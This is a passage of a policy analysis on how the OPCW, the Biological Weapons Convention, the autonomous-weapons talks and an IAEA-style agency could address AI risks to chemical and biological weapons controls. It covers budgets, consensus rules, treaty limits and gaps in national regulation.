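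Ukraine (2026) commended the working group, and Germany welcomed the report and the new post of AI Advisor. China's ambassador, Shen Bo, praised the OPCW's forward-looking approach in the general debate. He called for open and inclusive discussions on AI, presented the Shanghai workshop as a practical result of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and asked the OPCW to put more resources into international cooperation (Shen, 2026).

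The United States and Russia also spoke on emerging technologies, but the Council's report lists only the speakers' names. Russia took part as an observer. Krychkovska (2025) reported in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that Russia had failed to win a Council seat for the third year running. Iran, which has a seat, spoke on terrorism and several other subjects that week but is not listed as a speaker on emerging technologies.

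The EU, China and India all accepted that the OPCW should deal with AI. The EU emphasised expert advice, China emphasised training and cooperation, and India wanted to know the cost first. None of their statements made hiring data scientists a priority.

### From the advisory board to the Conference

The OPCW's Director-General told the Council that the report still needed formal adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board and then his own endorsement. He had released it early so that states could start discussing it. The OPCW had scheduled the board's next session for 5 to 8 May 2026.

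The Director-General took just over two months to respond to the board's previous report, which was dated 4 April 2025. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) was dated 10 June, four weeks before the Council met. A similar interval would have brought a response on AI in July 2026. It is unclear which recommendations the Director-General endorsed, or whether he left some of them to his successor. Members had appointed the next Director-General in 2025, so much of the follow-up would fall to someone who had not commissioned the study.

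The Conference adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027 in late 2025, before the working group finished. Its November 2026 session was its first regular opportunity after the report came out to revise the 2027 figures for AI work, but it is unclear whether it did so. Without a revision, new posts would normally have to wait for the 2028–2029 budget, which the Conference is due to adopt in late 2027, about 20 months after the report.

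### Recommendation 10: hiring AI specialists

In Recommendation 10, the working group advised the secretariat to seek staff with expertise in AI, including data scientists and software engineers, which it called critical if the OPCW is to benefit fully from advances in AI. Elsewhere in its report, the group added AI governance to these skills and explained that the secretariat needs them to be an informed user and evaluator of AI tools. Hotchkiss and Mousannif mention two further aims, building capacity inside the organisation and making it less dependent on outsiders.

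Several other recommendations depend on hiring these experts. Without a data scientist, the secretariat would have to trust a supplier's figures on how often its software misreads a declaration. Without a software engineer, it would struggle to maintain a model on offline computers, because the supplier could not log in to repair it. Someone who knows AI governance would have to decide which documents staff may put into which system. If the OPCW bought the tools before hiring the experts, it would be choosing the tools without their advice.

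Two data scientists, an engineer and a governance specialist could cover these jobs. If each cost 150,000 euros a year (an invented figure), the team of four would cost 600,000 euros, or about 0.7% of the OPCW's 2026 budget. That is a small share, but a government that wants the budget frozen would probably ask which four existing posts the OPCW could give up.

The OPCW may also find it hard to attract and keep specialists, because technology companies can pay much more. It generally limits professional staff to seven years' service. This suits a field where recent experience matters, but a declarations system must keep working after the people who built it leave. At least two members of staff should therefore understand each system well enough to run it.

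Nationality is another constraint on hiring. At the Conference in November 2025, China called for faster progress on the OPCW's action plan on geographical representation, so that more people from developing countries could work in the secretariat. If all the AI posts went to Americans and Western Europeans, the members who approve the next posts might well object. India, China, Brazil and many other countries have engineers with the right skills, so a broad search need not lower standards.

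A government could instead lend the OPCW a specialist, or pay for one. This would be quicker than creating a post, but the specialist might leave after a year or two, and other members might suspect divided loyalties. The OPCW would have to keep the specialist away from other countries' declarations, which would rule out much of the work. The AI Advisor can help write job descriptions and judge suppliers' offers, but one person cannot also build and maintain the systems.

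### Competing demands and late payments

Work on AI has to compete for money and staff with work the OPCW is already obliged to do. The OPCW plans 241 industry inspections in 2027, up from 210 in 2026. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that higher travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing even the 2026 plan. Work in Syria also takes up a great deal of staff time. More than 100 locations there may have been involved in the former government's chemical weapons programme, and the secretariat had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

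Even after a budget is approved, the money may arrive late. States are supposed to pay within 30 days of receiving their yearly bill. In 2025 so many paid late that the secretariat drew 3.0 million euros from its Working Capital Fund, a reserve for temporary shortages, and narrowly avoided drawing on it again in November. That sum would pay for the invented four-person team for five years. Under Article VIII of the convention, a state loses its vote if its debt reaches the amount due for the previous two full years, unless the Conference makes an exception. The rule puts no pressure on a government that pays six months late every year.

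The OPCW has sometimes found other money for large single purchases. Security improvements at its headquarters will cost 6 million euros. The organisation raised most of this by reallocating cash surpluses, and the Netherlands, as host country, pledged 1 million. Members could also agree to use a surplus to buy secure computers for AI. A surplus is unsuitable for salaries because there may not be another one the next year.

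Donors have paid for much of the OPCW's visible AI work so far. The secretariat's regular staff also worked on the donor-funded projects, so the donors' share of the total cost is hard to calculate.

Voluntary contributions vary widely in size, and donors usually restrict how the OPCW may use them. According to CBW Events, South Korea gave 83,000 euros for OPCW activities in March 2026. That would pay one of the hypothetical specialists for just over six months. By then, a trust fund for assistance to Ukraine had received 8.2 million euros and still held 4.8 million. The secretariat could not spend that balance on data scientists, even in a year when late payments forced it to draw on its reserve.

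Developing countries have their own complaint about how the OPCW spends its money. Blaak Sow (2026) spoke for the movement's members and China in *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, expressing deep concern that the secretariat had moved considerable sums out of its programme for international cooperation and assistance since 2018. The group wanted the programme to have a special fund that could keep unspent money and perhaps receive part of any cash surplus. It also wanted states to approve the mandate and budget of the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology, where the secretariat introduced its first AI-supported platform in 2025.

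The Non-Aligned Movement has good reason to support training and twinning, which would benefit from a larger cooperation budget. But the same governments may see a declarations system or an assistant for staff as competing for money they want to spend on courses and equipment. The secretariat could improve its chances of approval by including both kinds of project in one proposal, for example by giving national authorities a copy of any software it develops for reading declarations.

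The regular budget should pay for the specialists and for maintaining the systems, because both have to continue when a donor loses interest. Donations and surpluses are less reliable, so they suit pilots, equipment and individual courses. If donations paid for the specialists too, the AI work could become as dependent on donors as the IAEA's nuclear security programme is.

### Negotiating by consensus on biological weapons

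The OPCW's members can vote if they fail to reach consensus, but the working group of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot. The 2022 review conference gave the group seven subjects to address, including verification, assistance and science. The package under negotiation includes the proposed scientific advisory body, whose first topic could be AI.

After the December 2025 annual meeting failed to adopt a programme of work, the negotiators had little time left. They had agreed to add a session in February 2026, but they took its days from the August session.

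Progress in February was slow, and the chair appeared frustrated, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). Russia called the discussion only a "first reading" of the text, although the group had been working since 2023, and the chair firmly rejected this description. Many delegations wanted the new advisory body to aim for fair geographical and gender representation, while the United States wanted to delete every reference to it. Delegates also noticed that a plan gaining support was circular. It required the advisory body's chair to compile a list of committee members before the review conference, but only the review conference could create the body.

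By August the secretariat was marking passages of the draft green if delegates had agreed to them in a formal meeting and yellow if they had agreed to them informally. On the second day of the session, 90.6% of the text was green. Afterwards, the convention's support unit calculated that 93.5% was green or yellow. Because the second figure includes yellow text, the difference between the two does not show how much progress the delegates made that week.

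CBW Events describes several disagreements that remained after the August session:

| Subject | Disagreement | Position after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the new bodies | How far they must work by consensus | The chair set the question aside |
| Annual meeting of members | Whether it should take on some of the new tasks | The chair set the question aside |
| Sanctions and export controls | Importers want to challenge refusals; exporters want to keep the final say | Partly agreed |
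| Assistance fund | The United States objected to donors that are not states parties | Open |
| Verification | The United States questioned references to legally binding measures | Almost all topics for future talks agreed |

Before the session, CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent meetings. But in August the United States raised several of the recorded objections, including one on representation that no other delegation joined. The delay therefore did not come from one political camp alone. The United States and Iran together asked for more time to consider a compromise on the yearly reports, and the members adopted a revised version that afternoon.

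The search for consensus can weaken a programme, as happened with the assistance fund. India recalled that the discussion had begun with a fund paid for by regular contributions from all members. To win more countries' support, negotiators made the contributions voluntary. The United States then objected to accepting money from outside the membership, a restriction that would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not. An AI course under this convention might rely on the same fund.

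On the third day, five groups negotiated different subjects behind closed doors at the same time, which was difficult for countries with only one delegate present. A delegate who missed a compromise in one room could still reject it later in the full meeting.

### Why partial agreement does not count

Delegates accepted the green passages *ad referendum*, which in this negotiation means on the assumption that they would later agree on the whole document. If they do not, no state has to stand by its earlier acceptance of a part, so a text that is 93.5% complete has no legal effect.

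This rule protects governments that accept a weak paragraph on verification only because they expect a strong one on assistance. Otherwise the first could take effect without the second. But the rule also makes the percentage of settled wording a poor guide to the chances of success, because the unsettled passages cover some of the oldest disputes in the convention. Members have argued over export controls for decades.

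The talks could still succeed, since diplomats often save their final concessions for the last days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether to move the effort to another treaty, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

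The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. In August the chair suggested that the review conference might have to put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, parts of the package could wait until the following review conference in 2032.

### Voting compared with consensus

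Voting is faster than requiring every delegation to agree. Suppose each of the 119 delegations at the December 2025 meeting had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept it is 0.99^119, or about 30%, while a two-thirds majority would be practically certain. The 30% is only an illustration, because real delegations influence one another and trade concessions, but the difference between the two rules is large under any realistic assumptions.

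The record supports this. The OPCW's Conference adopted its 2018 decision on identifying perpetrators the month after states asked for a special session. By contrast, the biological weapons group had spent 55 working days on substance by the end of August 2026 without adopting any of its proposals.

However, the OPCW's vote did not end the dispute. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) reported that Russia's ambassador was still telling the Council in October 2025 that the work exceeded the convention. A month later the Russian Federation (2025) refused to recognise the work as legitimate and complained that the OPCW ignored proposals that did not serve Western interests. It cited an Iranian proposal on the security of civilian chemical plants, which it said the Council had rejected without discussion. Shen repeated China's objection in March 2026 and praised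 the OPCW's work on AI in the same speech.

In March 2026 the Director-General said that the 2018 decision instructs the secretariat to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and that the policy-making organs would have to decide separately about any other country. The states that won the 2018 vote would therefore have to win another before the OPCW could set up a similar investigation elsewhere.

For AI, the choice between a vote and wide agreement depends on who has to act after the decision. A vote is enough to create posts or buy computers, because members owe their contributions whether they supported the budget or not. It is much less useful for twinning or a list of misuse indicators, since a state that resents the decision can decline to find a partner or report cases. Although the secretariat would do the work on unknown agents alone, that work also needs wide agreement, because a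 divided vote would encourage suspicions about the work's purpose.

Consensus is therefore worth some delay, but the delay needs a limit. The OPCW's members could hold the consultations that India requested and agree in advance when they will end. If they still disagreed about the AI posts at that point, the Conference could vote on them with the next budget.

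## Where the authority of these bodies ends

The OPCW cannot order an AI company to change, delay or withdraw a product, and neither can the IAEA or the bodies that serve the other treaties. This limit comes from the treaties themselves, so a full budget, more staff, the support of every member or better relations with industry would not remove it.

### Limits written into the treaties

The treaties bind states. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* sets out Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which each state party promises never to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. A company cannot join the convention, so it cannot break it and can only break national law.

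The treaties also ban weapons and purposes, and an AI model is neither. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (unless intended for permitted purposes), the munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. Software that plans a synthesis fits none of these descriptions. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the general purpose criterion applies to toxic chemicals and their precursors, so it does not cover the tools chemists use to find them either.

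None of these bodies has a regulator's powers. The OPCW's functions, listed in Article VIII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, do not include licensing software, testing it without the owner's consent, pausing a release or imposing fines. Even when a state breaks the rules, Article XII allows the members only to restrict its rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. The IAEA's Board can cut off the agency's assistance to a state and report that state to the Security Council, but it cannot fine a reactor operator.

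Under the principle of speciality, a treaty body has no mandate to address AI risks unrelated to the weapons it covers. This is a problem when one model poses several dangers. Suppose a chatbot gives useful help with a nerve agent, a virus, a radioactive device and a cyberattack. The OPCW could study the nerve agent, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention could discuss the virus, and the IAEA could consider how to protect the radioactive source. No treaty body would deal with the cyberattack or judge the model as a whole.

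### The duty of states to control companies

The treaties restrict companies indirectly, through obligations on governments. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VII National Implementation Measures*). The state must also pass criminal laws against these acts and tell the OPCW what measures it has taken.

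The duty extends to a state's citizens abroad, but for conduct abroad the article mentions only natural persons, not companies. A programmer who helped a weapons project while working overseas should therefore be open to prosecution at home. A foreign subsidiary of the programmer's employer would be subject mainly to the laws of the country where it operates.

The OPCW leaves each government to assess what it needs to carry out Article VII, given its constitution, existing laws and chemical industry. An OPCW checklist for legislators includes the ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to break the convention. The secretariat can therefore ask a government whether its law covers people who supply software to a weapons project, but it has no right to an answer from the supplier.

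Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (University of Oregon text) requires states to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of the banned items. "Prevent" arguably requires more than a criminal law that punishes violations afterwards. A government could cite the article when requiring companies that sell biological design tools to check their customers. But the article does not mention software, and no organisation reviews whether states comply with it.

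### Can releasing a model break the ban?

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to criminalise only what it forbids. If releasing a dangerous AI model counted as developing a chemical weapon, or as helping someone else develop one, every member would have to outlaw it without an amendment to the convention.

Developing a chemical weapon starts well before anyone makes a chemical, because it normally includes choosing a molecule and planning its synthesis. A defence ministry that trained a model to find a deadlier nerve agent for its arsenal would therefore be developing a chemical weapon, even if it did all the work on a computer. National law should treat a private group with the same aim in the same way.

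Most AI developers do not aim to produce chemical weapons. A model that predicts toxicity helps drug companies discard harmful candidates, and the Chemical Weapons Convention permits research on protection against chemical weapons, which includes working out what an attacker might use. Urbina and colleagues generated toxic molecules on a computer to warn of the danger. The convention judges chemicals by their purpose, and it would be strange to apply a stricter rule to the software that describes them.

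The ban on assistance is more promising for those who want to hold developers responsible, because it covers help given "in any way" to "anyone". Information can be help, and a model, unlike a textbook, can suit its advice to a particular user's equipment and mistakes. But criminal law usually requires the helper to know what he is helping with. The American statute that implements the convention, for example, punishes people who "knowingly" develop a chemical weapon or assist someone else in doing so. A developer who releases a model publicly knows that somebody might misuse it, but not who or how.

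Courts may also read the words narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a doorknob to injure her husband's lover. The chemicals and her purpose fitted the statute's definition, but the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime.

The table applies these arguments to four kinds of conduct. Its answers are matters of judgement, because no court is known to have decided a case about an AI model.

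| What the developer does | Developing a weapon? | Assisting? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for a weapons project | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps serving a customer after police warn that he is making a nerve agent | Only if the developer shares his aim | Probably |
| Releases a model without safeguards after its own tests show strong help with weapons | No | Disputed; depends on whether national law punishes recklessness |
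| Releases an ordinary chemistry model that someone later misuses | No | No |

On balance, the convention does not make an open release illegal in itself. But it sets a minimum, and a government that finds the minimum too low can pass a law requiring developers to test such models before releasing them.

### A chemistry model that anyone can download

In a hypothetical case, a 30-person company based in a member state trains a model that plans chemical syntheses and predicts toxicity. It puts the model's files online with a licence that forbids illegal use and a filter that users can delete. Four thousand people download the model within a week, and the OPCW learns about the release from a news article.

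| What the OPCW could do | Basis | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the Scientific Advisory Board what the model adds to existing tools | Article VIII, on scientific advice | The board cannot declare the release unlawful |
| Download the model and test it | Article VIII, preferably with the Executive Council's agreement | No right to the training data or unreleased versions |
| Write to the company and offer advice | Needs no special power | The company can ignore the letter |
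| Consult the government through its national authority | Article VII, under which states undertake to cooperate with the OPCW | The government need not act against a lawful release |
| Brief the other national authorities | Article VIII, on technical assistance | They cannot recall copies |

The secretariat would find this model easier to study than a closed one, because it could download the publicly available files. It would still need a secure computer and a chemist who can tell a workable synthesis from one that only looks plausible. Any briefing would have to avoid drawing attention to the model's most dangerous functions.

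The OPCW could not order the company to take the files down, impose a fine or forbid the next version. The company's own government might not be able to either. Export controls often exempt software that is already public, and many countries have no law on AI models. The company might agree after ten days to withdraw the model, but if only 1% of the 4,000 people who have it put it back online, there will be 40 new places to get it.

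The convention becomes much more useful if police catch someone using the model to plan a poison attack. That person has committed a crime in any country with proper implementing laws, and governments must give one another legal assistance. The company is probably safe from prosecution unless it knew about the plan.

### Could a challenge inspection reach a data centre?

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another member at short notice if it suspects a breach. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, such a challenge inspection can take place at "any facility or location" under the other state's jurisdiction or control. This wording does not exclude data centres.

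A request for an inspection must concern possible non-compliance with the convention, so whether it is within scope depends on the reason for it. If country X has evidence that country Y's army is designing nerve agents on particular servers, X is alleging that Y is developing chemical weapons, and the request is within scope. If X complains only that a company in Y trains unsafe models, it is not alleging a breach by Y. X could try to argue that Y has neglected its duties under Article VII, but inspecting the servers would be a poor way to examine Y's laws.

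The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Stopping a request requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote. A weak request could therefore go ahead if enough members sided with the requesting state, although the Council can later make a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the cost.

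The inspectors would then bring equipment for detecting chemicals, but the building would contain none. Y must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows Y to cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the site. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless Y agrees to extend it.

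Y would also have plenty of time to move the evidence, because it must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, Y could copy a 2-terabyte model elsewhere in about 27 minutes and then delete the original. Nerve agents are much harder to remove without leaving traces.

Inspectors could legally enter the data centre under a challenge inspection, but they would probably not find the model. They would be more likely to succeed at the laboratory where chemists tested the design. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so a request to inspect a data centre is unlikely.

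A request for clarification is more realistic. One state can ask another to explain a suspicious activity, directly or through the Council, and the other state must answer within ten days. In the United States, according to regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles these requests and can write to the company concerned. The requesting state would get its information from the American government and could not demand answers directly from the company.

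### The talks on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have gone further and tried to write rules for one use of AI, in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. Experts began discussing these weapons in 2014, and in 2016 a review conference set up a formal group. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a report by the United Nations (2025). This wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft.

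The group met for ten days in each of the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave delegates a draft and revised it as they commented. *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 version, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. A drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley would therefore count, but not one whose operator picks each tank.

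#### The September text

Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 member states reached agreement on the night of Friday 4 September 2026. A United Nations transcript (2026) shows that delegates received the draft final report only on the morning of the session that considered it. Campaigners were accusing leading countries of delay before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

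In den Bosch described the text at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterises the weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance, and covers accountability and ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

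Governments disagreed at once about what they had accepted. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating a binding protocol. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and that the work should not be a step towards a treaty. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

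#### The November review conference

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the November review conference. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

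The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant step forward. The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not only its elements. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome. An ICRC working paper (2026) had proposed the critical elements of a binding instrument a week before the expert group finished.

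Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, although JURIST describes them as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, more than the 86 states that a two-thirds vote would have required. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

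After 12 years the members have a non-binding text, even though autonomous weapons are a comparatively easy subject for a treaty. They are weapons, and they mostly belong to the armed forces of the negotiating states. Rules for privately owned AI models with many peaceful uses would have neither advantage.

### Proposals for going further

Some campaigners want the OPCW to set standards for AI in chemistry. It has the chemists to do this, and a standard written with 193 governments could save vendors from following dozens of national ones. The proposal is sound if the standards are advisory, for example guidance on how to test whether a model helps with nerve agents. Binding standards would require a treaty amendment, which any member could block. The OPCW would then also need inspectors who understand software.

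James Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that an international agreement on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic. He says leaders accepted limits on nuclear weapons because they shared a fear of war, and that no comparable fear exists about AI. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States, and China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress. He also thinks each additional participant makes agreement harder, which would rule out starting at the United Nations.

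The autonomous weapons talks support Lewis's view that it is hard for many states to agree, though the United States was among the countries that resisted a treaty. His view of the danger is less convincing. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change the reasons for not using them. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that laboratory work is still an obstacle for beginners. The risk that a disease will spread back to the attacker may deter a government, but would do less to deter someone who does not care about surviving. Lewis also overlooks the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

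Others want a new agency modelled on the IAEA. In "Governance of superintelligence" (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for the most capable AI systems. It would inspect them, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment. The next month, António Guterres said that he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

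#### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison works best for hardware. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The IAEA also shows that rival governments can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites when they fear the alternative more.

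Checking for theft by measuring stocks works badly for AI models themselves. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. If a thief takes that much from a store, an inspector can detect the loss by measuring what remains. A 2-terabyte model can be copied onto a pocket-sized drive, and the original stays in place, so nothing is missing.

Nuclear inspectors can also use physical differences that AI lacks. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, whereas weapons usually need about 90%, and instruments can measure the difference. But the same AI model file can help a student with homework or help a poisoner make a nerve agent. A small chemistry model might also need so few chips to train that an agency monitoring the largest data centres would not detect it.

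OpenAI's proposal would give the new agency powers the IAEA lacks. National regulators license nuclear reactors and can shut them down. The IAEA advises them on safety and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An agency modelled more closely on the IAEA would ask governments to declare their largest computing sites and send inspectors to verify the declarations. These inspections might help enforce an agreed limit on training, but they would not show whether a finished model was safe.

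### Who can regulate AI now

The European Union has the clearest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's code of practice includes chemical and biological weapons among those risks. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require its withdrawal from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum would be 300 million euros, more than three times the OPCW's budget for 2026.

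The imagined 30-person company might escape even this law. A model that only plans syntheses and predicts toxicity is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A treaty body could help by pointing out this gap to legislators.

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

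In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet for discussion. Both cover a much wider range of AI risks than the OPCW can, and include countries with no AI industry. But the Assembly confined them to non-military matters, and neither can order a company to do anything. The OPCW could usefully supply the panel with chemical expertise, provided its advice was limited to misuse by civilians.

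### The danger of mistaking treaty work for regulation

When asked what the government is doing about AI and chemical weapons, a minister could point to a working group, a conference and several workshops. These are real, but none of them obliges a developer to do anything. If parliament mistook them for regulation, it might delay legislation. Similarly, a company could mention its talks with the OPCW when customers ask about safety, even if the OPCW had never examined its product.

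There is little evidence that this has delayed any law so far. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, five months before the OPCW's working group began its study, and the American proposals came later. Stopping the treaty work would give legislators no new powers or arguments, and they would lose the help of chemists who can check whether a test for dangerous knowledge includes the right questions. Small countries would also lose one of their few sources of advice.

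Limited work by these bodies is therefore better than none if people can see its limits. The OPCW's working group set a good example by accepting that the organisation has no mandate to govern AI misuse. The secretariat could follow it by stating, in every publication about a company or tool, who, if anyone, has tested the safeguards and which government, if any, has the power to enforce them.
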